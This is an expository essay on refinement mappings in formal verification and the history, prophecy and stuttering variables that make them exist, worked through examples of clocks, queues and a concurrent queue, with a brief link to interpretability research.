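# Refinement mappings, history and prophecy variables, and when an abstraction map must exist

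## What a refinement mapping is and why one can be missing

A refinement mapping is a function that turns each state of a detailed system into a state of a simpler description of the same system. Computer scientists use these functions in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that hardware and software behave as they should. The detailed system may be a circuit, a program or a protocol that runs on many machines, and the simpler description may be of a queue or a clock. If a suitable function exists, every run of the detailed system translates into a run that the simpler description allows, so people who use the system can reason about the description instead of the details.

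Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, trace the idea to Tony Hoare, who proposed an "abstraction function" for sequential programs in 1972. Lamport recalls in a later note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) that the method was well established by the mid-1980s. But the function can be missing even when the system is correct. In the 1988 paper, Abadi and Lamport studied when it must exist for concurrent systems, and proved that, under three conditions, one can always supply it by adding variables to the detailed system.

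Researchers who look for a simple algorithm in a neural network's activations are also looking for a map from detailed states to simpler ones. If such a map exists no matter what the network does, they learn little about how the network works by finding one. So it helps to know exactly what makes a map exist.

### States, behaviours and stuttering

A table of inputs and answers completely describes a program that reads an input, prints an answer and stops. Many systems keep running, and for these Abadi and Lamport use behaviours, which are infinite sequences of states that the system may pass through. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives the example of a clock that shows only the hour, whose behaviour is 12, 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever. If a system halts, its behaviour repeats the last state for ever.

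A state is a pair (e, y), where e is the visible part, which an outside observer sees, and y is the internal part. In a queue, e shows which elements go in and come out, and y is the list of elements now waiting. A description allows the visible behaviour e0, e1, e2, … if it allows the complete behaviour (e0, y0), (e1, y1), (e2, y2), … for some internal states y0, y1, y2, …. The internal states serve only to specify the visible behaviours. Lamport (2019) reports in *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables* that some early researchers wanted to leave internal states out of descriptions because nobody can observe them. He disagrees, and challenges anyone who shares their view to describe a first-in-first-out queue in English without mentioning its contents.

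A stuttering step is a step that leaves the state unchanged. Descriptions have to allow such steps. Suppose the hour clock also displays minutes. Between one change of the hour and the next, there are now 59 steps in which the minute changes and the hour stays the same. A description that required the hour to change at every step would be false of this clock, even though its hour display works correctly. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) compares this to having to rewrite a description of a planet's orbit whenever a small spacecraft orbits the same star. Abadi and Lamport therefore admit only descriptions that remain true or false when stuttering steps are added or removed. Such a description allows the sequence e0, e1, e2, … if and only if it allows e0, e1, e1, e1, e2, ….

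Under this convention, if a user takes the number 7 out of a queue twice in a row and the visible state is only "get 7", the second operation looks just like a stuttering step. Lamport avoids this by adding to the visible state a marker that flips between 1 and −1 with each operation.

### State machines, safety and liveness

A state machine consists of a possibly infinite set Σ of states, a set F of initial states, and a relation N, which contains the pair ⟨s, t⟩ if the machine may go from s to t in one step. The behaviours it generates are the infinite sequences of states that start in F and in which each step either belongs to N or stutters, leaving the state unchanged. The machine is nondeterministic if some state has more than one possible successor, as in a queue to which the user may next add any number.

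Requirements on behaviours come in two kinds. A safety property rules out something bad, such as elements leaving a queue in a different order from the one they entered in. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. For example, an attempt to add an element to a queue that is not full must eventually succeed. Lamport's book defines both exactly. A behaviour satisfies a safety property if and only if every finite beginning of it does, where the beginning is completed by repeating its last state for ever. Any violation therefore occurs at a definite point. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states is the beginning of some behaviour that satisfies it. For example, no finite observation can refute "x eventually equals 42", because x may still reach 42 later.

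A state machine alone specifies only a safety property. It can always stutter, so it can stutter forever, and a state machine for a clock therefore allows the clock to stop. Abadi and Lamport add a fourth component, a set L of behaviours that they call the supplementary property. It usually expresses a liveness requirement, for example that the clock never stops. The full description (Σ, F, N, L) allows the behaviours in P = M ∩ L, where M is the set of behaviours that the state machine generates.

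### What "implements" means

Let S1 and S2 be two descriptions of this form, where S1 is the lower-level implementation and S2 is the higher-level specification we check it against. S1 implements S2 if every visible behaviour of S1 is also a visible behaviour of S2. S1 need not show every behaviour that S2 permits. The definition also ignores internal states. Jim Saxe, in a short review printed with Abadi and Lamport's report, pictures a client who orders a box with a certain circuit inside and receives a brick of epoxy with the right number of wires sticking out. The brick contains a different circuit, which is acceptable as long as the client cannot find out without breaking the brick open.

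The definition assumes that both descriptions use the same visible states, or at least that someone has fixed a translation between them. Suppose S2 requires a register to hold −3 at the start, and S1 puts the bits 1111100 there. Those bits represent −3 in ones' complement and −4 in two's complement, so we can't determine whether S1 implements S2 until someone specifies how to read them.

To prove that S1 implements S2, one has to show that for every complete behaviour (e0, z0), (e1, z1), (e2, z2), … of S1, there are internal states y0, y1, y2, … such that S2 allows (e0, y0), (e1, y1), (e2, y2), …. This is difficult because each y may depend on the entire behaviour of S1. The right choice of y5, for example, may depend on something that happened at the start, or on something that S1 will do a thousand steps later. One then has to reason about infinite sequences as wholes, and there are usually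 infinitely many of them.

The task is much easier if each yi depends only on the current state (ei, zi), because a function f with f(ei, zi) = (ei, yi) can then be applied state by state. In a small example from Lamport, the specification is a queue with one internal list, and the implementation has two lists. Users add numbers to the end of the first list and take them from the front of the second, and an internal step occasionally moves a number from the front of the first to the end of the second. The function f joins the lists, with the second in front. Adding a number lengthens the joined list at the back, and taking one shortens it at the front. The internal move leaves the joined list unchanged, so it corresponds to a stuttering step of the specification.

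### The four conditions

Abadi and Lamport define a refinement mapping from S1 = (Σ1, F1, N1, L1) to S2 = (Σ2, F2, N2, L2) as a function f from Σ1 to Σ2 that meets four conditions. Π(s) denotes the visible part of a state s.

- R1: f preserves the visible part. For every s in Σ1, Π(f(s)) = Π(s).
- R2: f takes initial states to initial states. f(F1) ⊆ F2.
- R3: f takes each step of S1 to a step of S2 or to a stuttering step. If ⟨s, t⟩ ∈ N1, then ⟨f(s), f(t)⟩ ∈ N2 or f(s) = f(t).
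- R4: f takes the behaviours of S1 to behaviours that satisfy the supplementary property of S2. f(P1) ⊆ L2.

One can check R1 and R2 on single states, and R3 on pairs of states. R4 concerns whole behaviours, but the reasoning usually stays local in practice because f acts on one state at a time. A typical argument finds a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink for ever, so the event that S2 requires must eventually occur.

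In practice, the check only needs to cover the states that S1 can reach. Lamport and Merz give the example of a system that outputs the average of all the numbers it has received. Their implementation stores the full sequence of inputs, their specification stores only a count and a sum, and f maps the sequence to its length and the sum of its members. The check would fail if it had to cover every conceivable state, because in one of them the sequence contains a marker that is not a number, which leaves the sum undefined. The system never reaches that state. The usual procedure is to prove first that every reachable state has the proper form, and then to prove the step condition for states of that form.

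Without R1, a mapping may be worthless. Engineers often want to translate visible states as well, for example when the specification is written in terms of messages and the implementation in terms of packets. Lamport warns that if we can choose that translation freely and add suitable variables to the implementation, then for any two descriptions there is a mapping under which the first implements the second. We therefore have to check what a mapping does to the visible variables before concluding anything from its existence.

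If a mapping f satisfies R1 to R4, then S1 implements S2. To see this, take any visible behaviour of S1. P1 contains a complete behaviour s0, s1, s2, … whose visible part matches it up to stuttering. Apply f to every state. By R2, f(s0) is an initial state of S2. By R3, each step from f(si) to f(si+1) is either a step in N2 or a stuttering step, so the state machine of S2 generates the new sequence. By R4, the new sequence is also in L2, so it is a complete behaviour of S2. By R1, its visible part is the same as that of the original sequence, so the visible behaviour of S1 is also a visible behaviour of S2.

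### Two clocks

Abadi and Lamport illustrate both success and failure with a pair of clocks. Both clocks show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. One advances by one second at each step, the other by ten. Both start at 00:00:00, and the supplementary property of each is that the clock never stops for good. An observer who sees only hours and minutes cannot tell them apart, because on both clocks the minute goes up by one again and again, with some stuttering in between. Each clock therefore implements the other.

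Let the one-second clock be the implementation and the ten-second clock the specification. The mapping f rounds the time down to the nearest multiple of ten seconds.

| One-second clock | After rounding down | Resulting step of the ten-second clock |
|---|---|---|
| 12:34:58 | 12:34:50 | |
| 12:34:59 | 12:34:50 | stuttering step |
| 12:35:00 | 12:35:00 | ten-second step |
| 12:35:01 | 12:35:00 | stuttering step |

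R1 holds because rounding the seconds down to a multiple of ten never alters the hour or the minute. R2 holds because 00:00:00 maps to itself. For R3, if the last digit of the seconds is from 0 to 8, the next tick leaves the rounded time unchanged, which is a stuttering step. If the last digit is 9, the next tick advances the rounded time by ten seconds, which is a step of the ten-second clock. R4 holds because a one-second clock that never stops for good reaches a multiple of ten seconds again and again, so the rounded time never stops for good either. The result is a behaviour of the ten-second clock with nine stuttering steps for every step that changes the state.

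### Three ways for the mapping to be missing

Abadi and Lamport say that methods based on refinement mappings usually succeed in practice when S1 implements S2. They describe three situations in which these methods fail even though S1 is correct. In each, one can repair the proof by adding to S1 either history variables, which record the past, or prophecy variables, which predict the future.

A refinement mapping can be missing when the specification keeps information about the past that the implementation does not need. Suppose that S2 has an internal three-bit clock, which runs from 000 to 111 and starts again, and requires the system to display up to three of the lowest bits. S1 has no internal state and displays 0 and 1 alternately. Its visible behaviour is that of the lowest bit, so S1 implements S2. But S1 has only two states, and f would have to assign one clock value to each. If f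 maps 0 to 000 and 1 to 001, the step from 0 to 1 is fine, but the step from 1 to 0 takes the clock from 001 back to 000 instead of on to 010, which breaks R3. No other choice works, because S1 returns to the same state after two steps and the clock returns to the same value only after eight. In the conference version of the paper, Abadi and Lamport use an unbounded clock, which never returns to an earlier value.

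The same thing happens in less artificial systems. Lamport reverses the averaging example so that the specification stores every input and the implementation stores only a count and a sum. After the inputs 3 and 5, the implementation holds a count of 2 and a sum of 8, and displays the average, 4. After the inputs 4 and 4, it is in the same state. The specification stores a different list in each case, but a function can return only one list for that state.

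A mapping can also be missing because the specification makes a nondeterministic choice earlier than necessary. Abadi and Lamport's example is a system that displays ten arbitrary values one after another. S2 chooses all ten before displaying the first and keeps the list in its internal state. S1 chooses each value as it displays it and has no internal state. Both have the same visible behaviours. Before S1 displays anything, its state contains no information about the values to come. But S2 must hold a complete list while the screen is still blank, so f must map S1's blank state to a state of S2 with a particular list. If that list starts with 3, S1 may still display 7 first. Mapping S2 to S1 is easy because the mapping can simply discard the list.

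This difficulty arises in the design of distributed systems. Lamport describes a queue to which users on different continents add elements at almost the same time. The natural specification fixes the order of two elements by the time both users' operations have finished, but an algorithm may leave the order open until someone removes an element. In between, the algorithm's state does not determine the list that the specification requires.

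In the last situation, the specification must take more steps than the implementation does. Let the ten-second clock be the implementation and the one-second clock the specification. The ten-second clock can change the minute display every six steps, but the one-second clock must take 59 internal steps between minute changes. By R3, each implementation step yields at most one specification step, so six steps can advance the one-second clock by at most six seconds, when it has to advance by sixty. Letting the ten-second clock stutter does not help, because a stuttering step leaves its state unchanged and f, as a function of that state, returns the same time as before. Lamport's queues fail in the same way when the one-list queue has to implement the two-list queue, because the one-list queue has no step to match the internal move from one list to the other.

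## History variables, which record the past

The three-bit clock has no refinement mapping because the implementation's state does not record how often its display has changed. We can fix this by adding a history variable, an extra internal component of the state that records past events and never affects the rest of the system. The variable is used only in the proof, so nobody has to build it into the hardware or software.

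### Conditions H1 to H5

Abadi and Lamport define what it means for a variable to record the past without interfering. Let S = (Σ, F, N, L) be the original description and Sʰ = (Σʰ, Fʰ, Nʰ, Lʰ) the version with the history variable. A state of Sʰ is a pair (s, h), where s is a state of S and h is the record. Let π be the function that drops the record, so π(s, h) = s.

- H1: Σʰ ⊆ Σ × V for some set V. Each state of Sʰ is a state of S with a record attached.
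- H2: π(Fʰ) = F. Each initial state of S has at least one initial record, and Sʰ cannot start anywhere else.
- H3: If ⟨(s, h), (s′, h′)⟩ ∈ Nʰ, then ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N or s = s′. If we ignore the record, each step of Sʰ is a step of S or a stuttering step.
- H4: If ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N and (s, h) ∈ Σʰ, then ⟨(s, h), (s′, h′)⟩ ∈ Nʰ for some h′. Whatever the record contains, Sʰ can still take every step that S can take.
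- H5: Lʰ = π⁻¹(L). A behaviour of Sʰ satisfies the supplementary property if and only if it satisfies L once we drop the record.

Under these conditions S and Sʰ have the same visible behaviours. Sʰ adds none because deleting the record from every state of any behaviour of Sʰ gives a behaviour of S. The result starts in an initial state of S by H2, each of its steps belongs to N or stutters by H3, and it satisfies L by H5. Its visible part is unchanged because the record is internal.

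Sʰ loses no behaviour of S, because we can attach records to any behaviour s0, s1, s2, … of S one state at a time. By H2, there is a record h0 for s0. Given (si, hi), H4 gives a record for si+1, and if S stutters we keep the old one. We can therefore continue for ever, and by H5 the result satisfies Lʰ. A refinement mapping from Sʰ to a specification then shows that Sʰ implements the specification, and therefore that S does too.

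H4 is easy to break by accident. Suppose we add a step counter that starts at 0 and has no value after 7. Once the counter reaches 7, Sʰ cannot take another step, even where S can. Sʰ therefore lacks the behaviours in which S takes an eighth step, so a proof about Sʰ does not cover them.

H4 also implies that a history variable cannot slow a system down. The original step must be possible immediately from every pair (s, h), so the history variable cannot force extra steps before it. History variables therefore don't help when the ten-second clock has to implement the one-second clock.

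### The three-bit clock with a counter

S1 only alternates between 0 and 1, while S2 keeps all three bits of its clock. Let S1 start by displaying 0. We add a counter c that also starts at 0, goes up by one whenever the display changes, and returns to 0 after 7. A state is now a pair (b, c), where b is the displayed bit. We admit only pairs in which b is 0 when c is even and 1 when c is odd, which gives eight states instead of two. H4 holds because every counter value has a successor whose parity matches the new displayed bit, including 7, whose successor is 0.

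The refinement mapping is f(b, c) = (b, c in binary).

| Step of S1 with the counter | Step of the clock in S2 |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 000 → 001 |
| (1, 1) → (0, 2) | 001 → 010 |
| (0, 2) → (1, 3) | 010 → 011 |
| (1, 7) → (0, 0) | 111 → 000 |

S1 now reaches (0, 2) after two steps instead of returning to its first state, (0, 0). Because these states are different, f can map (0, 0) to 000 and (0, 2) to 010. R1 holds because f does not change the display, and R2 holds because (0, 0) maps to 000. If both descriptions require the display to keep changing forever, R4 also holds, because the counter changes whenever the display does.

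A smaller counter with four values would be enough if it went up each time the display returned from 1 to 0, because the display already supplies the lowest bit. But if the specification's clock is unbounded, the counter must be unbounded too, and a system with two states becomes one with infinitely many. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) uses an unbounded step counter as its example of a history variable.

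### Largest and smallest inputs

Lamport and Merz give an example that looks more like an ordinary program. A user sends integers to a server, one at a time. The server answers Hi if the number is the largest so far, Lo if it is the smallest, Both if it is both, and None if it is neither. An observer sees the latest input or answer and whose turn it is.

Two specifications describe this server. MinMax1 stores the set y of all numbers received so far. MinMax2 stores only the smallest and largest, in variables min and max that start at ∞ and −∞. Both give the same answers, so each implements the other.

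| Input | Answer | y in MinMax1 | min and max in MinMax2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both | {3} | 3 and 3 |
| 8 | Hi | {3, 8} | 3 and 8 |
| 5 | None | {3, 5, 8} | 3 and 8 |
| 10 | Hi | {3, 5, 8, 10} | 3 and 10 |

We can prove that MinMax1 implements MinMax2 without a history variable. The mapping sets min to the smallest member of y and max to the largest. If y is empty, it sets min to ∞ and max to −∞. When 5 arrives in the third row, y gains a member but its smallest and largest members stay the same, as MinMax2 requires.

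No refinement mapping exists in the other direction. MinMax2 is in the same state after the inputs 3 and 8 as after the inputs 3, 5 and 8, with min = 3, max = 8 and the answer Hi on display. A refinement mapping would have to start with y empty, by R2, and add each number to y when the server answers, by R3. It would therefore have to return both {3, 8} and {3, 5, 8} for the same state.

The mapping that sets y to {min, max} fails, even though the answers depend only on the two extremes. If 10 arrives after 3 and 8, the set changes from {3, 8} to {3, 10}, but MinMax1 has no step that removes a number.

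Lamport and Merz add a history variable h to MinMax2. It starts as the empty set, stays the same when the user enters a number, and gains that number when the server answers. The mapping then sets y to h. To check R3, we also need to know that min and max are always the smallest and largest members of h once a number has arrived. We need this to show that MinMax2 computes the same answer from min and max as MinMax1 computes from the whole set.

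They generalise this into a rule for adding history variables. For the initial state and each kind of step, we write an expression for the new value of h. The expression may use the old and new values of the ordinary variables and the old value of h, but the rest of the description must not depend on h. The expression always gives h some value, so adding h never blocks a step, and H4 holds automatically. We can check that a description follows the rule just by reading it. Liveness requirements stay the same, so if every input to MinMax2 must eventually receive an answer, it must still receive one after we add h.

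Remembering more sometimes makes a specification simpler, which is how Lamport and Merz answer the objection that MinMax1 is a bad specification because it remembers things no implementation needs. In MinMax1, for example, "the largest number so far" is most directly a statement about the set of all numbers so far. History variables are also useful when there is no second description to map to. For example, to prove that one kind of action always happens before another, we can add a history variable that records which actions have occurred. The claim is then about single states, which makes it easier to check than a claim about whole behaviours.

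### Ghost state and its origins

History variables are much older than the 1988 paper. In *Forward and Backward Simulations*, Lynch and Vaandrager (1995) trace the basic idea back at least to a 1968 report by Peter Lucas of IBM's Vienna laboratory. In 1976 Susan Owicki and David Gries used such variables to verify parallel programs. They called a set of variables auxiliary if its members appear only in assignments to members of the same set. If count is auxiliary, a program may therefore contain the line "count := count + 1", but may not test count in a condition or copy it into an ordinary variable.

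Owicki and Gries also used these variables to record each process's position in its program. In *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport observes that this was the only way they could avoid mentioning those positions explicitly in their proofs, and complains that it caused much confusion.

Lamport recalls in his note on Abadi and Lamport's 1988 paper that, by the mid-1980s, researchers knew they might need history variables to construct a refinement mapping. The paper added a definition of these variables that applies to any state machine, whatever language describes it. People also called history variables "ghost" variables, and programmers still speak of ghost state. "Ghost" now often covers auxiliary variables of every kind, as in Alastair Reid's 2019 reading note on the paper.

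### Recording the whole run

H1 to H5 put no limit on how much a history variable may record. At the extreme, h is the sequence of all states so far in the run, and each step appends the new state. Two runs with different pasts then never reach the same state, because their records differ. Abadi and Lamport add this record as the first step of their completeness proof, and Lynch and Vaandrager call a similar construction "unfolding".

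History variables are sometimes all we need. Lynch and Vaandrager call a description deterministic if it has a single initial state and its visible behaviour so far determines its current state. They prove that if S2 is deterministic, S1 implements S2, and only one run leads to each state of S1, then a refinement mapping f exists. The value of f at a state of S1 is the state S2 reaches when we replay the visible part of the run leading to that state. They work with visible actions instead of visible states, but the same idea applies to MinMax1, where the inputs so far determine the set y.

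But when h records everything, f can depend on anything that has happened. The replay uses only the visible part of the record, so it doesn't depend on the internal variables of S1. The earlier mapping from MinMax2 to MinMax1 is a small example, since it sets y to h without using min or max. We could add the same h and use the same mapping for any server that gave the same answers, even if it kept its numbers in a sorted list or spread them over several machines.

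Such a mapping works for proving that the answers are right, but it doesn't show how the server stores what it needs to compute them. In the MinMax proof, that information comes from the separate fact that min and max are the extremes of h. A small record can be more informative than a complete one. For example, the four-valued counter for the three-bit clock shows that S1's state is just two bits short of what S2 keeps.

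### Choices that depend on the future

A refinement mapping may not exist even when history variables record the entire past. Abadi and Lamport credit the first example they saw to Herlihy and Wing, who studied queues and other objects shared between processes.

The system that displays ten arbitrary values shows why. S2 must already hold the whole list while S1's screen is still blank. At that point, a run of S1 that will begin with 3 has the same past as one that will begin with 7. Even a complete record of the past is therefore the same in both runs, so f must return the same list, although the two runs need different lists.

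Letting h start with an arbitrary value, such as a guess at the first number, does not get around this. H2 permits such a start, because one initial state may have several initial records. But suppose that f maps the blank screen with the record h to a list that begins with 3. By H4, S1 must still be able to display 7 next, whatever h contains. S2 cannot display 7 from a list that begins with 3, so that step breaks R3.

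## Prophecy variables, which guess the future

To map the blank screen to a list that begins with 3, we have to prevent the system from displaying 7 next. A history variable can't do that, because H4 keeps every original step possible, so we use a prophecy variable, an extra internal component of the state that holds a guess about the future and blocks any step that contradicts it. The run that starts with 7 is still possible, because the blank screen now comes in several copies with different guesses, and that run starts from a copy whose guess begins with 7.

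Suppose that the ten displayed values are digits. The prophecy variable p holds the digits still to come, so the blank screen corresponds to 10¹⁰ states, one for each possible value of p. A history variable h holds the digits already displayed, and the refinement mapping produces the list h followed by p. Displaying a digit moves it from the front of p to the end of h, so the combined list never changes, as S2 requires.

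### Conditions P1 to P6

Abadi and Lamport define prophecy variables by reversing time in the conditions for history variables and adding one condition. Let Sᵖ = (Σᵖ, Fᵖ, Nᵖ, Lᵖ) be the description S with the prophecy variable. Its states are pairs (s, p), where p is the guess, and π(s, p) = s. The simple version, which adds no extra steps, has the following conditions.

- P1: Σᵖ ⊆ Σ × V for some set V.
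- P2′: Fᵖ = π⁻¹(F). If s is an initial state of S, Sᵖ may start in s with any guess that Σᵖ attaches to s.
- P3: If ⟨(s, p), (s′, p′)⟩ ∈ Nᵖ, then ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N or s = s′.
- P4′: If ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N and (s′, p′) ∈ Σᵖ, then ⟨(s, p), (s′, p′)⟩ ∈ Nᵖ for some p. Whatever the guess after a step of S, some guess before the step leads to it.
- P5: Lᵖ = π⁻¹(L).
- P6: For every s in Σ, the set π⁻¹(s) is finite and nonempty. Each state of S has at least one guess, but only finitely many.

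P1, P3 and P5 are H1, H3 and H5 with guesses in place of records. Under H4, any record before the step has a corresponding record after it. P4′ reverses time, so any guess after the step has a corresponding guess before it. In the ten-digit example, if the system has just displayed 7 and the remaining guess is p′, the earlier guess was 7 followed by p′.

P2′ requires more than H2, which only requires each initial state to have some initial record. When we build a sequence of guesses backwards, we can't choose the guess we reach at the start, so Sᵖ must accept all of them. P6 has no counterpart among the history conditions. It is needed because every behaviour has a first state but need not have a last one.

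### A counter that stops somewhere from 0 to 9

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the definition with a machine that picks a number from 0 to 9 by counting. Its state is (i, b), where i is the visible number and b is an internal marker that becomes true when the number is final. The machine starts at (0, false). While b is false, it may add 1 to i, as long as i stays below 10, or it may set b to true and stop. There is no liveness requirement, so the machine may also stutter forever without setting b.

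The prophecy variable j predicts how many more times the machine will count. The augmented states are

- (i, false, j) with i ≥ 0, j ≥ 0 and i + j < 10, and
- (i, true, 0) with 0 ≤ i < 10.

The machine may start in (0, false, j) for any j from 0 to 9. A counting step goes from (i − 1, false, j + 1) to (i, false, j), and a final step goes from (i, false, 0) to (i, true, 0). The 20 original states become 65, because (0, false) has ten possible guesses, (1, false) has nine and so on down to (9, false), which has one, and each of the ten states with b true also has one. (In the original definition i can be any natural number. Strictly, P6 then fails for i ≥ 10, which the machine never reaches, so we leave those states out.)

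If the initial guess is 3, the machine can only take these steps:

| State | i + j | Step that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, false, 3) | 3 | |
| (1, false, 2) | 3 | count |
| (2, false, 1) | 3 | count |
| (3, false, 0) | 3 | count |
| (3, true, 0) | 3 | final step |

The sum i + j never changes, so the initial guess fixes the final number. But if the machine stutters forever at (1, false, 2), the guess is only an upper limit.

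P4′ holds because each (i, false, j) with i > 0 has the predecessor (i − 1, false, j + 1), and each (i, true, 0) has the predecessor (i, false, 0). H4 fails because the original machine can count from 6 to 7, but the augmented machine can't do so from (6, false, 0). It can from other states, such as (6, false, 1).

Now suppose that a specification chooses the final number n before it starts counting. While the original machine is at 0, its state does not determine n, so there is no refinement mapping. With the prophecy variable, we can set n to i + j. Each counting step then leaves n unchanged, and the machine's final step maps to a stuttering step of the specification.

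### The endless run

If we replace 10 with ∞ in both descriptions, the original machine may stop at any natural number or count forever. The augmented machine starts in (0, false, j) for any natural number j. P1 to P5 still hold, but P6 fails because the state (0, false) can now be paired with infinitely many guesses.

The augmented machine can still stop at any number, but it can't count for ever. Each counting step lowers the guess by 1, so a machine that starts with a guess of one million can count at most a million times. The behaviour 0, 1, 2, 3, … has disappeared, even though every step of the original machine is still possible from at least one copy of its state. The prophecy variable has in effect added a liveness requirement that the counter must eventually stop. If we used it in a proof, we could wrongly conclude that the original machine always stops.

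Abadi and Lamport reject the alternative of dropping P6 and requiring only that Sᵖ and S have the same visible behaviours, because one would then have to prove by other means the kind of fact that the method should supply. However, because of P6's finiteness condition, their completeness theorem requires "finite invisible nondeterminism" in the specification.

### Why some sequence of guesses always fits

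Under the six conditions, S and Sᵖ have the same visible behaviours. Sᵖ adds none, for the same reason as with history variables. It is harder to show that Sᵖ loses none.

For any behaviour s0, s1, s2, … of S, we need guesses p0, p1, p2, … such that Sᵖ can go from (s0, p0) to (s1, p1), then to (s2, p2) and so on for ever. If S stutters, we keep the same guess. We build the sequence backwards from any point n, because a guess chosen from the front may block a later step. By P6, there is at least one guess pn for sn, and P4′ then gives us pn−1, pn−2 and so on down to p0. So some chain of guesses works for the first n steps, however large n is.

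These chains may not extend one another, since the chain for n = 100 may start with a different guess from the chain for n = 101. Abadi and Lamport combine them with König's lemma, which states that a tree with infinitely many nodes has an infinite path if each node has only finitely many branches. With one chain for each n, there are infinitely many chains but only finitely many guesses for s0, so some guess p0 begins infinitely many of them. There are also only finitely many guesses for s1, so some p1 comes next in infinitely many of the chains that begin with p0. Continuing in this way gives an infinite sequence of guesses in which Sᵖ allows every step. P2′ allows Sᵖ to start in (s0, p0), and P5 ensures that the whole behaviour satisfies Lᵖ.

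The unbounded counter also has a chain for every n, with the guesses n, n − 1, …, 0. But a chain that starts with the guess m can have at most m counting steps. So no initial guess is shared by infinitely many of the chains, and the argument fails at its first step.

### The Herlihy and Wing queue

In the counter and the ten-digit display, we chose a specification that decides too early. The same problem arises with an ordinary queue when several processes use it at once. *Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) defines such a shared object as correct, or linearizable, if each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. If one process adds x to a queue while another adds y, either addition may take effect first, so x and y may leave in either order. But if the addition of x ends before the addition of y starts, x must leave first.

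Herlihy and Wing also give a queue algorithm that meets this condition. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Linearizability! Refinement! Prophecy!* reproduces the algorithm and explains it with an infinite array of initially empty slots and a counter called "back" that holds the number of the next free slot. To add a value, a process reserves the next slot by increasing "back" and then, in a separate step, writes the value into that slot. To remove a value, a process reads "back" and checks the reserved slots in order, starting at slot 0. At each slot, it takes whatever is there and leaves the slot empty in one indivisible step. It returns the first value it finds, or starts again from slot 0 if it finds none.

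Suppose that process A adds x, process B adds y, and process C tries to remove a value.

1. A reserves slot 0.
2. B reserves slot 1.
3. C reads that "back" is 2, checks slot 0 and finds it empty.
4. A writes x into slot 0 and B writes y into slot 1. Both additions end.

C will check slot 1 next, but another process D may start removing values before C moves. The run can continue in either of these ways:

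| What happens next | Order in which the values leave |
|---|---|
| C takes y from slot 1 and returns it. D then starts a removal and gets x. | y, x |
| D starts a removal and gets x, then starts another and gets y. C finds slot 1 empty. | x, y |

Both orders are correct because the additions overlapped. But the specification has an internal list, and both x and y must be in it after step 4. If the mapping gives [x, y], the first continuation fails, because C returns y while x is still at the front. If it gives [y, x], the second fails, because D returns x first. Nor can the mapping treat C's removal as having already taken effect, because in the second continuation D returns both values and C returns neither. No history variable can help, because both continuations have the same past.

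If A had written x before B reserved slot 1, the order would be settled. C could include slot 1 in its search only if it read "back" after B reserved that slot. By then x would already be in slot 0, so C would find x first unless another process had taken it.

A prophecy variable can predict the order in which values will leave the queue. Lamport and Merz keep the prediction simple by dividing the proof into two parts, joined by an intermediate specification. This specification replaces the list with a partially ordered set, in which x comes before y only if x must leave first. In our example, x and y have no order after step 4. The first part shows that the algorithm implements the intermediate specification, and the second shows that the partially ordered set implements the ordinary queue. Only the second part needs a prophecy variable, and it can be reused for other queue algorithms. According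 to Surfing Complexity, Herlihy and Wing themselves mapped each state of the algorithm to a set of possible lists.

### Stuttering variables

The ten-second clock can't implement the one-second clock through a refinement mapping because it takes too few steps. Before each tick, it needs nine extra steps that leave its own state unchanged. The simple conditions P2′ and P4′ don't allow for these steps, so Abadi and Lamport replace them with more general ones.

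- P2: If we drop the guess from an initial state of Sᵖ, we get an initial state of S. For each initial state s of S and each guess p attached to it, Sᵖ can reach (s, p) from one of its own initial states by finitely many steps (possibly none) that change only the guess.
- P4: If ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N and (s′, p′) ∈ Σᵖ, then for some p, Sᵖ can go from (s, p) to s′ with some guess, and then reach (s′, p′) by finitely many steps (possibly none) that change only the guess.

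The König argument still works if each link in a chain can stand for several steps. But a single variable then has to both predict the future and add the extra steps, and Lamport and Merz find it easier to use a separate variable for each. They add the steps with a stuttering variable s, which is normally 0. To insert K steps before an action, the system sets s to K when the action is possible, then reduces s by 1 at a time. When s is 1, the system performs the action and resets s to 0. No other action can occur until s is 0.

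For the ten-second clock, K is 9. If T is the clock's current time, including its hidden seconds, the refinement mapping returns T when s = 0 and T + (10 − s) seconds otherwise.

| Ten-second clock | s | One-second clock |
|---|---|---|
| 12:34:50 | 0 | 12:34:50 |
| 12:34:50 | 9 | 12:34:51 |
| 12:34:50 | 8 | 12:34:52 |
| 12:34:50 | 1 | 12:34:59 |
| 12:35:00 | 0 | 12:35:00 |

The table leaves out the values of s from 7 to 2, which work the same way. Every step now advances the one-second clock by exactly one second, and the minute changes at the right moment. The clock's liveness requirement rules out the whole system stopping, so the countdown always ends after nine steps.

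Stuttering variables also repair the proof that a one-list queue implements the two-list queue. We add one step before each removal and map it to the internal move from the first list to the second. Before this added step, the mapping places all elements in the first list.

The number of extra steps may depend on the state. Lamport and Merz give the example of a queue stored in an array, where removing the front element means shifting all the others forward one by one. To match these shifts, a queue that removes the element in a single step needs more extra steps when it is longer.

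### Predicting the next action

The 1988 prophecy variables proved hard to use. Lamport, one of their inventors, and Merz report that defining one was challenging even in simple examples, and that they never managed it for a realistic example. The difficulty comes from P4′, which requires us to start from an arbitrary guess about the future and work out what the guess must have been one step earlier. Programmers usually reason forward, from the present state to the next.

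In 2015 Abadi proposed techniques to make prophecy variables easier to use. Lamport and Merz found them hard to understand and looked for a different kind of variable. Theirs predicts which of several actions will happen next, and we can add it by following a rule. Suppose the system can perform an action Ai for each i in a set P, as well as other actions.

1. At the start, p may be any member of P.
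2. The system may perform Ai only if p = i, and p may then change to any member of P.
3. All other actions leave p unchanged.

We can show that this loses no behaviour by reading any behaviour of the original system from the start. Whenever we have to choose a value for p, we look ahead to the next of the actions Ai and choose its index i. If none of these actions happens again, any value will do. The rule always permits the right choice, so we need neither P6 nor König's lemma, and P may be infinite.

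Lamport and Merz give a small example based on the averaging system. A user enters a number, and the system adds it to the sum and displays the new average. Suppose only the average is visible, and the implementation sometimes cancels an input before processing it. A cancelled input changes nothing an observer can see, so the system still implements the specification, which has no cancel action.

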